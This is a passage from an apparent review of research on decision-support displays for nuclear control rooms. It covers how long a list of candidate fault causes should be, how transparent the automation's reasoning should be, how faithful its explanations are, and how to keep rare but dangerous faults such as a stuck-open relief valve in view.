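An experienced operator may not want a list at all. *To Recommend or Not to Recommend* (Mastrianni, Kim and colleagues, 2025) cites research in which people under time pressure relied more on recognising familiar situations and less on comparing options systematically. An operator who works this way needs one workable response and enough evidence to confirm it. Comparing 12 possible causes is slower, and the operator may be right to avoid it when the fault is familiar.

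Recognition is less reliable for an unanticipated failure, because the operator may mistake it for a familiar one. The crew at Three Mile Island made this mistake when they took the rising level in the pressuriser as a sign of the situation they had learned to prevent. A display that showed only one cause would have helped them if it showed the stuck valve, but it would have removed whatever doubt they had if it showed the cause they already believed.

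### Experiments with longer and shorter lists

In the closest experiments on list length, people labeled pictures and text with the help of software. Many of these experiments used prediction sets, which are lists that a program builds to contain the right answer at a stated rate, such as 95% of the time.

In *Designing Decision Support Systems Using Counterfactual Prediction Sets*, Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez (2023) collected 194,407 answers from 2,751 people, who sorted 1,200 images into 16 categories. They showed the same images with lists of different lengths to separate the effect of list length from that of image difficulty. When the right answer was on the list, people were more accurate with shorter lists, except on very easy images.

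Part of this effect comes from better odds of guessing right. Participants in the main version had to choose from the list, and someone guessing between two answers will be right half the time, compared with 6% of the time for 16 answers. A shorter list therefore helps even if it saves the reader no effort, as long as the answers it drops are wrong. Designers of a plant display can't be sure that they will be when the fault is rare. Straitouri and Gomez Rodriguez also found that people did worse when they could answer outside the list. Plant operators still need that option, because the real failure may not be in the software's model.

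Unnecessary suggestions can make people less accurate, even on a very short list. *Conformal Prediction Sets Improve Human Decision Making* (Cresswell, Sui and colleagues, 2024) reports a randomised trial with 450 people and three tasks: naming objects in photographs that appeared for 0.22 seconds, identifying the emotion in online comments, and classifying names in sentences. For each task, 50 people worked without help, 50 always saw three suggestions, and 50 saw a list whose length varied with the certainty of the software's prediction. The variable lists averaged between 1.7 and 2.5 suggestions and contained the right answer about as often as the fixed lists did. People were more accurate with the variable lists in all three tasks.

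The variable lists often contained a single answer when the software was confident, and people did best with those. In a follow-up on the emotion task, Cresswell and colleagues raised the average list length from 2.49 to 2.77 suggestions, and accuracy fell from 59.1% to 56.9%. They did not test whether this small drop was statistically significant.

The effect on speed was less consistent. Variable lists made people clearly faster in only one of the three tasks, and in the emotion task people with no list were fastest on average. Participants had no time limit, but most of their pay was fixed, so they had a reason to finish quickly. The trial is better evidence that extra suggestions reduce accuracy than that they slow people down.

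A third experiment used much longer lists. In *Evaluating the Utility of Conformal Prediction Sets for AI-Advised Image Labeling*, Zhang, Chatzimparmpas and colleagues (2024) asked 600 people to label 16 images each from 1,000 possible labels. They saw no suggestions, one suggestion, ten suggestions, or a list of variable length. Overall, participants labelled 41% of the images correctly without help, 63% with one suggestion, 64% with ten and 66% with the variable list. Sessions averaged about 20 minutes, and people shown the longer lists needed only slightly more time.

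These times suggest that people skim a long list, although the time budget assumes they read it line by line. Skimming leads them to miss right answers. When people given ten suggestions mislabelled an ordinary, undistorted image, the right label was on their list 80% of the time. On hard undistorted images, people given lists of varying length were right 74.2% of the time when the lists averaged eight labels and 52.8% when they averaged about 51. The second group of images was also harder for the software, so list length explains only part of the difference.

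Zhang and colleagues also distorted some images with heavy blur, snow or frost, to imitate conditions the software had not been trained for. The table shows accuracy on the hard distorted images. The figures in brackets show how often the display contained the right label.

| What people saw | Images whose variable lists averaged 30 labels | Images whose variable lists averaged 91 labels |
| --- | --- | --- |
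| No suggestions | 23.6% | 52.2% |
| One suggestion | 16.9% (0%) | 40.9% (10%) |
| Ten suggestions | 36.3% (60%) | 30.1% (20%) |
| Variable list | 45.1% (90%) | 51.1% (90%) |

The first column gives the best experimental support here for a long list. In unfamiliar conditions, the software's top suggestion was always wrong, and people did much better with about 30 suggestions than with one. But even when the right label was on the list, they missed it about half the time.

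In the second column, ten suggestions did more harm than one, even though they contained the right label more often. A likely reason is that ten suggestions look like a complete set of possibilities. About 60% of the people with one suggestion described searching the full catalogue of labels for a better match, compared with about a quarter of those with longer lists. If plant operators behave the same way, a list of ten causes that omits an unmodelled failure could make them less likely to look further than a single wrong diagnosis would. Each column covers only ten images, though, so the result could depend on which images the researchers picked.

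*Conformal Prediction and Human Decision Making* (2025) says that how people use prediction sets is still an open research question, and suggests letting experts query a set for the outcomes that matter most to them. In a plant, an operator could ask whether the relief valve might be open and learn that this cause is listed thirtieth, without reading the 29 above it. This would be fast, but it would help only an operator who had already thought of the valve.

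### Advice with a countdown clock

Mastrianni and colleagues tested AI advice on clinicians who treat serious injuries. They recruited 35 and analysed the answers of 34, who each worked through 12 simulated cases of injured children. In each case, the clinicians heard a report of about a minute and a half, then had 30 more seconds on a countdown clock to decide whether the child needed a blood transfusion and whether they needed brain surgery. This gave 816 decisions in all.

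Three of the cases had no AI support. In another three, a display summarised the patient's condition as the report went on. In the remaining six, the display also recommended for or against each treatment at the end of the report, and three-quarters of these recommendations were correct.

The odds of a correct decision were 1.8 times as high with the summary and recommendations as with no support. The summary alone produced no clear improvement. Decision times were about the same in all three conditions.

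This is weaker evidence than it looks for giving a hurried expert a definite recommendation. The difference between the two displays was not statistically significant. Whether a recommendation was right or wrong also had no detectable effect on accuracy, which is odd if the clinicians gained by following good advice. They saw a correct recommendation in 203 decisions, but then switched from a wrong answer to the right one in only 15 of them. Their last answers before the recommendation appeared were already more accurate in this condition than in the condition without AI, at 64% against 56%, so something other than the recommendations may explain part of the improvement.

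In the study, the clinicians gave about half of their first answers before hearing the physical examination findings, and they changed only 11% of their answers later. In a third of the decisions that came with a recommendation, they had answered and moved on before it appeared. A plant operator who decides this early won't benefit from a complete list of causes that comes later, so what the display shows first has a large influence.

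People also seem to rely more on advice when they are hurried. Mastrianni and colleagues describe an earlier experiment in which non-experts were better at moving away from a wrong prediction when they had more time. *When Two Wrongs Don't Make a Right* (2024) reports that, across 560 estimates in a pathology task, reliance on AI advice rose modestly under time pressure, from 0.49 to 0.55 on a scale from 0 (complete disagreement) to 1 (complete agreement), while confidence barely changed. People who are short of time get more use from a single correct answer, but they also find it harder to resist a single answer that is wrong.

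### When a delay is worth having

Reading explanations delays bad actions as well as good ones. The leak at Three Mile Island averaged about 320 gallons a minute over the first 100 minutes. If the operators had spent two minutes reading 12 explanations before they closed the block valve, they would have lost about another 640 gallons, or 2% of what escaped in those 100 minutes. They also mistakenly throttled the emergency injection, which cut the flow into the loop by more than 900 gallons a minute. Two more minutes of reading before that would have put more than 1,800 extra gallons into the loop.

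The delay would have done little harm because an automatic system was already responding correctly. A delay is much more harmful when operators have to act. After Davis-Besse lost all its feedwater in 1985, for example, a crew that stopped to read a long list would have had less time to restore the supply.

A crew can also divide the list. Three people sharing 45 explanations would read 15 each and finish in 150 seconds. If the true cause is thirtieth on the list and each person takes every third line, one of them reaches it after 100 seconds. They then have to tell each other what they found and compare, for example, a stuck valve on one person's list with a broken pipe on another's. In an emergency they may not all be free to read, as when the operator at Davis-Besse was away behind the control panels. Sharing makes a list of a few dozen explanations manageable, but three people would still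 need 40 minutes to read 729.

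## Do trained operators do better when they can see more of a system's reasoning?

A display that names a single cause can show a little or a lot of how the software reached it. It might show only "relief valve stuck open", or it might add the pressure reading, the rule the software applied and what will happen if nobody acts. Transparency is designers' term for how much a display lets operators see of what automation is doing and why. More transparency, like a longer list of causes, gives the operator more to read, but all of it concerns one conclusion.

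### Three experiments with nuclear crews

The most realistic tests used licensed crews in a full-scope simulator, which reproduces a whole plant. *Human Performance Benefits of The Automation Transparency Design Principle* (Skraaning and Jamieson, 2019) reports three such experiments. The first two made small automatic devices more visible. These include interlocks that block unsafe actions, controllers that hold a level or temperature steady, and programs that switch groups of components on or off in sequence.

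*Agent Transparency, Situation Awareness, Mental Workload, and Operator Performance* (Van de Merwe, Mallam and Nazir, 2022) reviews 17 studies, including the three experiments, and describes what the crews saw. In the first two experiments, the displays marked automatic activity beside the relevant component. Crews also had separate screens for following controllers and programs in detail, and they received spoken and visual messages about what the automation was doing.

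In the third experiment, automation carried out the procedures itself, taking the plant from a cold start to 50% of reactor power, and operators stepped in when something failed (Jamieson and Skraaning, 2018, *Apostasy in Level of Automation Modelling*). The transparent version had two extra screens, which showed the current step, any alerts, and past and upcoming actions. Without those screens, operators had to work from the plant's readings alone. The table shows how greater transparency affected the crews.

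| Measure | Small automatic devices (experiments 1 and 2) | Automation running the plant (experiment 3) |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Responding to upsets | Faster | No clear benefit |
| Noticing abnormal readings and verifying information | Better | Worse |
| Achieving operating goals | Better | No difference |
| Workload, as operators rated it | Lower | No difference |
| Situation awareness | Better in experiment 2 only | No difference |

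Situation awareness is an operator's grasp of what is happening and what is likely to happen next. In the first two experiments, the operators rated their own situation awareness, and van de Merwe and colleagues note that the rating scale may measure confidence instead. The faster responses are better evidence that transparency helped.

It may have helped partly because an automatic controller's activity often contains information about the plant. Suppose a tank starts to leak 5 litres a minute, and the controller keeps the level steady by letting in 55 litres a minute instead of 50. The level gauge looks normal, and the only sign of the leak is that the inlet valve has opened wider. An operator who can see this may find the leak while it is small. An active automatic system can camouflage a component's failure in this way, which *Operator Performance in Highly Automated Nuclear Plants* (Skraaning,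 2024) lists among the ways automation can fail its operators. The extra screens in the third experiment mostly showed the automation's progress through its own tasks.

Skraaning and Jamieson concluded that designers should be cautious about extending the principle to automation that takes over procedures. In *Towards a Deeper Understanding of Automation Transparency* (2020), Skraaning, Jamieson and Joe later cited the third experiment as a case where transparency overloaded operators and distracted them from their main work. Operators had to monitor the plant and the automation at once, and Van de Merwe and colleagues similarly suggest that the separate screens may have drawn their attention away from the plant.

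This is plausible, but the third experiment differed from the others in too many ways to confirm it. It used a different kind of automation, put the information on separate screens, and involved operators who were not used to automation that controlled a whole plant. The researchers also varied staffing, overview displays and scenario difficulty. The operators may also have had few problems that transparency could fix. Jamieson and Skraaning searched the data for moments when operators had lost track of the plant and found 17 probable cases. After experts examined these cases, Jamieson and Skraaning concluded that the deterioration they had expected was absent.

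The third experiment did not directly test a decision-support system, because such a system leaves control of the plant to the crew. Its results still support showing the evidence for a diagnosis next to the relevant readings. For example, a note that the relief valve should have closed by now would probably help more beside the pressure trend than on a separate screen.

### A diagnosis aid and unpractised faults

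None of those experiments tested software that diagnoses faults. Sassen, Buiël and Hoegee (1994), in *A laboratory evaluation of a human operator support system*, built such a program for a simulated nuclear plant. It detected faults and gave operators the causes and consequences it had inferred. The researchers thought it might leave operators with too little to do if they merely followed its advice, or too much if they had to understand and check one more system.

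Operators who had the program were better than a control group in a model of a normally equipped control room at diagnosing malfunctions caused by several failures at once, and malfunctions they had not practised in training. The Three Mile Island accident fits both descriptions, because the crew faced closed feedwater valves and a stuck relief valve together and were poorly trained for the combination.

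The result supports giving crews diagnostic software for unanticipated failures, but only failures that the software's model covers, because the model must have covered the faults the program diagnosed. The control group had no program, so the diagnosis alone could explain the improvement, and the result doesn't show that operators benefited from the program's reasoning. A fairer test of transparency would give both groups the same diagnosis but only one group the reasons for it.

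Listing the consequences may have mattered too. Unit 2's procedure for a stuck relief valve left out the danger, which a program that listed consequences could have shown in one line.

### Automation that nobody notices

In remote-controlled machinery and computer networks, some engineers aim for "transparent" technology that works so smoothly its users forget it is there. Skraaning and colleagues call this "seeing-through" transparency, as opposed to "seeing-into" transparency, which reveals the automation's workings. A nuclear plant needs some of both, since no crew could follow every controller.

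The Boeing 737 MAX shows what can go wrong with hidden automation. Its engines made it more likely than earlier 737s to climb too steeply, so Boeing added software that pushed the nose down when a sensor indicated too steep an angle. Boeing assumed that pilots would never have to deal with the software, and neither the flight manual nor the training for pilots moving from older models mentioned it. On two flights, a faulty sensor activated it. The pilots could not see what the software was doing or why, and both aircraft crashed.

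Skraaning and colleagues accept that some automation need not be visible. Electronic stability control in cars, for example, silently corrects a skid, and they see little reason to explain it to the driver. They also wonder whether Boeing's software could have run safely in the background if it had compared several sensors.

Automation can be hidden from operators only if it never needs them to intervene. Decision-support software always needs an operator to accept or reject its advice, so the advice must be visible. The open question is how much of the calculation behind it operators should also see. Skraaning and Jamieson's definition of transparency helps here because it includes the effects of automation as well as its activities. The light at Three Mile Island showed the command sent to the relief valve, which is an activity, but not the effect of that command.

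### A model with three levels

Designers who want operators to see into a system still have to choose what to show. Many use the Situation Awareness-based Agent Transparency model, which a US military laboratory developed for people who work with robots and other computer agents. It has three levels, and each display includes the levels below it. Applied to a stuck relief valve, they might look like this:

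| Level | What it shows | Example |
| --- | --- | --- |
| 1 | What the software intends or proposes | Close the block valve |
| 2 | Its reasons | The relief valve opened, and the pressure has fallen past the point at which it should have closed |
| 3 | What it expects to happen, and how uncertain it is | Pressure should recover if the diagnosis is right; otherwise suspect a leak elsewhere |

The model is a convenient checklist, and eight of the 17 studies in van de Merwe and colleagues' review used it, but the evidence that each level improves performance is mixed. Skraaning and colleagues examined the research in 2020 and found that performance sometimes rose with the level of transparency and sometimes did not. Effects on workload were mostly weak, and improvements in situation awareness, which the model is named after, were few and small.

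The results are hard to compare, partly because designers have put the same information at different levels, so one experiment's level 2 display may resemble another's level 3. Researchers also measure the outcome differently. In one study that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, transparency improved situation awareness on one standard measure but not on another. Skraaning and colleagues judged that the model had not been validated and warned the nuclear industry to treat the research cautiously, because almost all of it comes from military command and control.

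The experiments did not test one use of the level 3 entry in the table. Unlike the entries for levels 1 and 2, it shows what should happen if the diagnosis is correct, so an operator who closes the block valve and sees no recovery knows within minutes to look elsewhere.

### When software proposes and a person decides

In six of the studies that van de Merwe and colleagues reviewed, people judged proposals from software, which is close to what plant operators would do. In three of the six, people accepted more of the good proposals and rejected more of the bad ones when they could see more of the software's reasoning. None of the six found any change in workload. Decisions became slower in one study and faster in two.

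In another of the six, airline pilots acted as ground staff who had to divert aircraft to other airports. They checked the software's proposed plans less when they could see more of its reasoning. This saves time if the plan is sound. But people who follow wrong advice have often failed to check it properly, so an explanation that makes checking seem unnecessary could increase automation bias.

More recent experiments mostly favour transparency. In a 2024 experiment, *Transparency improves the accuracy of automation use*, people made more accurate decisions about whether to use automated advice when the automation was more transparent. They also reached correct decisions faster and reported less workload. The software also displayed whether it was "somewhat" or "highly" confident, but this did not make them more accurate. The NRC's guidelines recommend that a system show how certain its answer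 is and why. This evidence suggests that reasons deserve more space than confidence ratings, though using only two levels of confidence is a crude test.

Transparency can improve operators' overall accuracy without making them better at catching bad advice. *Transparent Automated Advice to Mitigate the Impact of Variation in Automation Reliability* (2023) compared high with medium transparency and found that people given high transparency accepted correct advice more often but were no better at rejecting wrong advice. Suppose software gives 100 recommendations, of which 90 are right, and an operator follows 80% of the right ones and 60% of the wrong ones. The operator makes 76 correct decisions. If more transparency leads the operator to follow 90% of the right recommendations, that rises to 85, but the operator still follows 60% of the wrong ones. In a failure the software doesn't model,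 its advice is likely to be wrong, so this operator would be no safer than before.

Participants in the same experiment decided faster and had a lower workload, probably because the reasons were shown as icons and graphics. Most earlier studies used text, which takes longer to read. For a plant, this suggests marking the suspect valve on a diagram and drawing a line across the pressure trend at the value where the valve should have closed.

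Not every experiment found a benefit from transparency. In *Supporting detection of hostile intentions* (2023), people gathered information to decide which ship was hostile. With the software's help, they took about 16 steps instead of about 20 and were more accurate. Adding transparency changed neither result.

Designers can also explain the software before an emergency. In *Transparent systems, opaque results*, Pharmer, Wickens and Clegg (2025) gave people an imperfect aid for avoiding collisions at sea. When the instructions before the task explained which factors the aid considered, people followed its advice more and performed better. An explanation given in training takes no reading time in an emergency. It could also tell operators what the software does not consider, such as a sensor missing from its model, which they would need to know to distrust it at the right moment.

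These experiments varied how much people saw but not how long they had to look at it, so they can't show whether reasons still help an operator with two minutes to act. The trial with clinicians and a countdown clock comes closer to testing this, but it did not vary the depth of the reasoning. Researchers could fairly easily give crews the same diagnosis with and without its reasons, under different time limits. Until someone does, the case for showing detailed reasoning in the first minutes of an emergency rests on experiments in calmer conditions.

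### What operators ask for

Heider, Stegherr and colleagues (2022), in *Learning Classifier Systems for Self-Explaining Socio-Technical-Systems*, interviewed staff at REHAU, a German manufacturer, about planned software that would suggest settings for its plastics machinery. Two interviewees who had started there as operators said that operators prefer explanations of two or three sentences, without graphs or formulas. One added that the software should explain its predictions only on request.

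This is thin evidence for a design rule, because Heider and colleagues held only four main interviews and none of the four people was working as an operator at the time. Their concern was also product quality, not reactor safety. But some of the interviewees' remarks probably apply more widely. They expected process engineers to want far more detail, because engineers have to work out what went wrong afterwards. They also thought that very experienced staff might need a deeper explanation before accepting a conclusion they had not reached themselves. One interviewee warned against tailoring explanations to each operator, since a supervisor called over to help would then face an unfamiliar screen.

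Intensive-care staff gave similar answers. For *Exploring the Requirements of Clinicians for Explainable AI Decision Support Systems* (2024), Clark, Wragg and colleagues held group interviews with seven doctors and nurses at a hospital in Bristol, England. The clinicians wanted a short summary, with the option to click for more. One doctor worried about no longer considering a fourth option if the software offered three. Much the same happened to the people who saw a fault tree with missing branches.

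Another doctor was confident that clinicians would ignore a wrong suggestion, saying, "We do that all the time". There is reason to doubt this, because many people in the experiments on automation bias accepted a wrong diagnosis despite a warning that the software could be wrong. People are poor judges of how often a display misleads them, even though they know whether it is pleasant to use.

Performance tests also give less support to showing reasons on request than the interviews do. In *Adaptable Automation Transparency*, Tatasciore, Bennett and colleagues let people choose how much of the software's reasoning to see. Greater transparency made people more accurate, but those who could choose their own level were no more accurate than those with a fixed one. Choice may still be worthwhile because it keeps the screen clear, but a busy operator may leave the reasons closed and lose the benefit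 of seeing them. A designer could reduce this risk by always showing the one or two readings that support a diagnosis and keeping the full derivation behind a button.

### Whether an explanation gives the real reasons

All of this assumes that explanations are faithful, meaning that they describe how the software reached its answer. Hanna and colleagues' derivations are faithful because they list the rules and facts that the program used. An operator could have caught the program's outdated feedwater advice by checking that list.

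Learned models are harder to explain. Skraaning and colleagues distinguish models that people can interpret directly from opaque ones that need an explanation afterwards. One common method for opaque models is LIME, which makes many small changes to the inputs, records how the model's answer changes, and fits a simple formula to the results to serve as the explanation. The head of REHAU's data department told Heider and colleagues that such explanations might be of little use to anyone but data scientists, depending on how closely the formula matched the original model.

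An explanation based on a stand-in for the model can mislead operators even when the stand-in closely matches the model. Suppose a model detects a stuck relief valve from a hot discharge pipe. In its training data the pressure nearly always fell at the same time, so a stand-in that uses the pressure agrees with the model in 98 cases out of 100, and the explanation reads "pressure is falling". Now suppose the model runs in a plant like Unit 2, where a known leak already keeps the pipe hot. The reactor trips, the pressure drops as it normally does after a trip, and the model reports a stuck valve. The operator checks the pressure, sees that it is falling, and trusts the diagnosis. But the model based its diagnosis on the hot pipe, which the operator would have known to discount because of the leak.

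Heider and colleagues favour learned models made of if-then rules, partly because the software can show which rules applied and which past examples shaped them. Their interviewees thought operators could follow the result only if no more than about four rules applied at once. The data specialists would still choose an opaque model if the rule-based one performed substantially worse, provided that engineers tested the opaque model rigorously. Plants therefore have to weigh explainability against performance, because a faithful explanation of a wrong diagnosis helps only the operators who have time to find the mistake.

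Skraaning and colleagues suggest "attainable comprehension" as a middle course for opaque software. Operators would get a simplified rationale that helps them justify the software's decisions and trust those decisions. They ask what risks this would bring. An obvious risk is that a persuasive rationale builds trust whether or not it accurately reflects how the software reached its decision.

A language model can either report another program's reasoning or do the reasoning itself. In the experiment by Dave and colleagues, PRO-AID had already diagnosed the faulty sensor when GPT-4 explained it, so engineers could compare GPT-4's list of failed checks with PRO-AID's results. If a language model makes the diagnosis itself, there is no separate list to compare. Its explanation is also generated text, and may be sensible without describing what produced the answer.

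Engineers can test any of these explanations by changing the reading it names. In the relief valve example, they would give the model the same data but with a steady pressure. If the model still reported a stuck valve, the falling pressure was not the reason. Engineers would have to run these tests before the plant installed the software, because an operator in an emergency has no time for them. They could test only the situations they thought of.

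## How can a display put likely causes first and keep rare, dangerous ones in view?

A good explanation of a diagnosis is little help if the display leaves out the fault that matters. A designer with room for only two or three causes needs a rule for choosing them, and the obvious rules treat a rare, dangerous fault very differently.

In an invented example, the pressure reading in a reactor is falling, and the software has three candidate causes: a failed pressure sensor, a small leak the crew already knows about, and a valve stuck open. Exactly one is real. Each cause has a loss, in arbitrary units, which is the harm done if that cause is real and the crew ignores it.

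| Candidate cause | Probability | Loss if ignored | Expected loss |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Failed sensor | 0.80 | 1 | 0.80 |
| Known small leak | 0.17 | 5 | 0.85 |
| Stuck-open valve | 0.03 | 1,000 | 30 |

### Ranking by probability or by expected loss

Ranking the causes by probability puts the valve last, so a display with two lines would omit it. An operator who wants to know the most likely cause needs this order, and the first cause listed will be right 80 times in 100.

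The expected loss in the last column is the probability multiplied by the loss, which gives the average loss per incident if a crew always ignores that cause. Over 100 such incidents, a crew that always ignored the valve would lose 3,000 units, while one that always ignored the sensor would lose 80. Ranking by expected loss therefore puts the valve first.

If the display shows that ranking as a single list, the top line will be wrong 97 times in 100, and an operator in a hurry may well take it for the software's best guess. Two labelled lines would avoid the confusion: "most likely: failed sensor, 80%" and "worst if missed: stuck-open valve, 3%". The known leak would then appear only on request, which seems acceptable here because the crew already has it in mind.

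The loss should include only harm the crew can still prevent. If a fault wrecks a pump before anyone can react, the display should not give that fault priority, however expensive the pump is.

### How a 95% list loses the valve

Prediction sets seem like a compromise between showing one cause and showing all of them. They are lists of varying length, which researchers tested on people labelling images. In the simplest version, the software adds causes from most to least likely until their combined probability reaches 95%. Here the total is 80% with the sensor and 97% once the leak is added, so the list leaves out the valve.

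This works only if the software's probabilities are right, so engineers usually calibrate the stopping point on past incidents whose cause they know. Suppose they have 99 such incidents. For each, they add the software's probabilities from the top of its ranking down to and including the true cause. They sort the 99 totals and take the 95th smallest, say 0.96. In a new incident, the software lists causes until the running total reaches 0.96.

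If the new incident comes from the same mix as the old ones, its total is equally likely to rank anywhere from 1st to 100th. It therefore has a 95% chance of being among the lowest 95, in which case the list contains the true cause. The guarantee holds even if the software's probabilities are poor, although the lists may then be long.

But the 95% is an average over all incidents. In 1,000 incidents like the example, the cause would be the sensor 800 times, the leak 170 times and the valve 30 times. A list of only the sensor and the leak would include the true cause 970 times, which exceeds the target, but it would miss all 30 stuck valves. A target of 99% would add the valve to the list in this case, but not if the valve's probability were 0.5% and the leak's were 19.5%.

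Engineers can instead set a target for each fault separately. For the valve, they would collect 19 incidents in which it had stuck and note the probability the software gave to a stuck valve in each. If the lowest was 2%, the display would show the valve whenever its probability was at least 2%, including in the example. The next incident in which the valve sticks is as likely as any of the other 19 to have the lowest probability of the 20, so there is a one in 20 chance that the display will miss it.

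A 95% guarantee that the display will not miss a fault requires at least 19 examples of that fault. A 90% guarantee requires at least nine, and a 99% guarantee at least 99. With no examples, the only way to guarantee that the display will not miss a fault is to show it all the time, whatever the readings are. A plant with 200 faults that have never happened would then have 200 permanent lines on its display.

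Simulators can supply the missing examples. For *Fault diagnosis in a complex system, such as a nuclear plant*, a Siemens patent from about 2000, Darken, Santoso and Erdmann trained their software on faults simulated at five sizes each, including an open safety valve on the pressuriser. But a guarantee based on simulated valves does not automatically extend to real ones. Cho and Lee warn that diagnostic models can lose accuracy because plant data differ from the simulator data used to train them. Calibration also cannot cover a fault that is missing from the model.

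### Which check should come first?

A display can also suggest how to find out which cause is real. Suppose the crew has two checks, each of which takes 30 seconds and is never wrong. They can read a second pressure sensor to find out whether the first has failed, or look at an acoustic monitor to find out whether fluid is rushing through the valve.

De Kleer and Williams's diagnosis program chooses the measurement that should leave the least uncertainty. It measures uncertainty by entropy:

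```
H = −(p1 log2 p1 + p2 log2 p2 + ...)
```

Each p is the probability of one candidate cause. Entropy is zero when one cause is certain and one bit when two causes are equally likely. In the example, entropy starts at 0.84 bits. On average, the second sensor reduces it by 0.72 bits and the acoustic monitor by only 0.19.

| First check | Uncertainty removed | Time to identify a failed sensor | Time to identify a leak | Time to identify a stuck valve |
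| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| Second sensor | 0.72 bits | 30 seconds | 60 seconds | 60 seconds |
| Acoustic monitor | 0.19 bits | 60 seconds | 60 seconds | 30 seconds |

By this measure the crew should read the second sensor first, because that identifies the cause 80% of the time. If the losses count, they should check the valve first, even though they will usually find nothing wrong with it. Suppose each loss builds up evenly over 20 minutes, so a 30-second delay adds a fortieth of it. Reading the second sensor first delays the discovery of a stuck valve, which adds an average loss of 30/40, or 0.75 units, per incident. Looking at the acoustic monitor first delays the discovery of a failed sensor, which adds an average of 0.80/40, or 0.02 units.

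Checking the valve directly also guards against missing a second fault. The example assumes a single fault, so if the sensor has failed, the valve must be working. In a real plant both could have failed, and a crew that found the broken sensor might stop looking.

### Weak points in the ranking

The valve ranks first by expected loss, and the leak would overtake it only if the valve's estimated probability were about 35 times too high. Estimates for rare events can be off by more than that. The Reactor Safety Study's range for small leaks spanned a factor of 100. If the valve's true probability were 0.03% instead of 3%, its expected loss would be 0.3, and it would belong at the bottom of both rankings.

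The losses are even easier to dispute. A figure of 1,000 for the valve might include the ruined reactor, an evacuation and the effect on other plants, and people will disagree about how to add these up. The figure also depends on what engineers understand about the fault. In 1978, a designer who relied on Three Mile Island's emergency procedure, which left out the danger of a stuck relief valve, might have set the loss at 5. That gives an expected loss of 0.15 and puts the valve last again. Ranking by expected loss is therefore still open to Hanna and colleagues' objection that a ranking favours whatever people already think is important, but it at least states that opinion as a number that others can question.

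A high loss can also put a rare cause first too often. At a loss of 1,000 units, the valve outranks both other causes whenever its probability is above about 0.09%, so it could head the list almost every time the pressure fell. In incidents like the example, a crew would see the warning about 33 times for each time it was true. Most crews would probably learn to ignore it, as they do an alarm that keeps sounding for no good reason.

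A quick check can keep the warning from staying on the display permanently. Suppose the acoustic monitor is right 99% of the time, whether the valve is open or shut. If it detects no flow, the probability that the valve is open drops from 3% to 0.03%, and the display can remove the line. If it detects flow, the probability rises to 75%, and the valve goes to the top of both rankings. In most incidents, the line then appears for about half a minute, and the crew can see why it disappeared.

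Designers who distrust precise estimates of loss could sort faults into a few severity classes and keep every fault in the worst class on the screen as long as it fits the readings. They would not have to estimate whether the valve fault is 200 or 2,000 times worse than a broken sensor. Someone must still put the valve fault in the right class, and the display becomes unwieldy if the worst class is large.

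### Displays that engineers have designed

The Delphi display comes close to this approach. *Development of the Delphi Display Concept for Alternative Explanations Decision-Making Support* (Weaver, Gwynne and St. John, 2018) describes a prototype that helps deepwater drilling crews detect a kick, an unwanted flow of oil, gas or water into the well that can lead to a blowout. Weaver and colleagues wanted to counter confirmation bias, which they describe as settling on one explanation too early and not considering others that fit equally well. The display shows the plausible explanations for the combination of warning signs the crew can see, from those that threaten the whole system to less serious ones, and which signs point to each explanation.

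In the invented example, such a display would show the valve because it fits the falling pressure, even though its probability is only 3%. Weaver and colleagues call preliminary evaluations of an early drilling prototype promising. Those results are encouraging but far from proving that their nuclear version, which was an initial design, would help a reactor crew.

The interface by Cho and Lee shows the most likely cause by default and lets the operator click to see the others. A button lights up when the software detects an abnormal condition, and it opens a single screen. The screen shows the top diagnosis and, next to it, the time left before a trip, coloured by urgency. On a plant diagram, the systems that contributed most to the diagnosis are red, and those that contributed less are orange or yellow. A table shows whether each entry condition for the matching procedure is true, and a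 warning appears only if a sensor is faulty. When the operator selects another candidate, the whole screen changes to match it.

The table of entry conditions is useful because it lets an operator see at a glance when a confident diagnosis does not fit the procedure. But nothing on the screen shows the danger of a cause that the software rates as unlikely. The red on the diagram marks a system's contribution to the diagnosis, so a stuck valve that contributed little to the leading diagnosis might have no colour. The time to trip measures urgency only up to the trip. At Three Mile Island, the reactor tripped within seconds, but the stuck valve caused damage over the next two hours.

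An older design from Westinghouse, a reactor manufacturer, deals with operators who are too busy to choose a procedure step. *An automatic plant state diagnosis system including a display selection system* (Lipner and Impink, 1991) describes software that displays the right step when it can identify the plant's state with certainty. Otherwise, it displays the steps for the likely states, ranked by likelihood. If the operator doesn't pick one within a time limit, the software displays the most likely one but does not carry it out. The system can also show what will happen if the present state continues.

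The time limit matters most when the crew is overloaded, which is also when a wrong default would do the most harm. In the example, an operator busy elsewhere would return to find instructions for a failed sensor. Lipner and Impink's display of consequences could reduce the danger if it covered every state on the list, not only the most likely one.

Darken and colleagues considered several displays for a Bayesian network, a model that calculates the probability of each fault from the readings. The simplest gives each fault a green, yellow or red light for a low, moderate or high probability. A 3% chance of a stuck valve would presumably be green, which most people associate with safety. Others use bars or words such as "unlikely", and one adds the two previous values of each probability, so an operator could see that a cause now at 3% was rising.

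They also weighed showing the probability of each fault against showing the most probable complete diagnosis, which may include several faults. The two can highlight different faults. Suppose the software gives a 30% chance that only fault A is present, 28% to B and C together, 27% to B and D together, and 15% to E. The most probable diagnosis is A alone, but B has a 55% chance of being present, so a crew that saw only "A, 30%" would not learn that B was nearly twice as likely. Darken and colleagues note that the leading diagnosis means little when many diagnoses have similar probabilities.

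The Argonne system relies on operators to ask questions. They can ask why it has ruled out other faults, or ask GPT-4 to describe a sensor's recent readings. When Dave and colleagues tried the second kind of question on the faulty temperature sensor, GPT-4 described a sudden rise in the average and spread of its readings and concluded that there might be a fault. For a healthy sensor nearby, it also described a rising average and a growing spread, and added that the readings were becoming less consistent, but concluded that the sensor was working normally. Both conclusions were right, but an operator comparing the two answers would have had trouble seeing why the conclusions differed.

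Enlit World's *New AI tool could change how nuclear plant workers solve problems* reports that PRO-AID, the underlying diagnostic tool, produces a probability for each possible fault. The display could therefore keep a dangerous fault in view without the operator having to ask about it. According to the article, the engineers took the demonstration as a sign that the system could be trusted in complex plants, but a single sensor fault that they injected themselves is weak evidence for that conclusion.

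The table shows where each design would probably put the stuck-open valve in the invented example, and how far its designers have tested it.

| Design | The stuck-open valve at 3% | Testing |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Weaver and colleagues | In view with the other explanations | Preliminary evaluations of the drilling version |
| Cho and Lee | In a list that opens on request | Evaluation with operators planned |
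| Lipner and Impink | Last in the ranking, and not selected after the time limit | The patent application describes a design, not a trial |
| Darken and colleagues, simplest version | In view with a green light | Simulated faults |
| Dave and colleagues | Available if the operator asks | One injected sensor fault |

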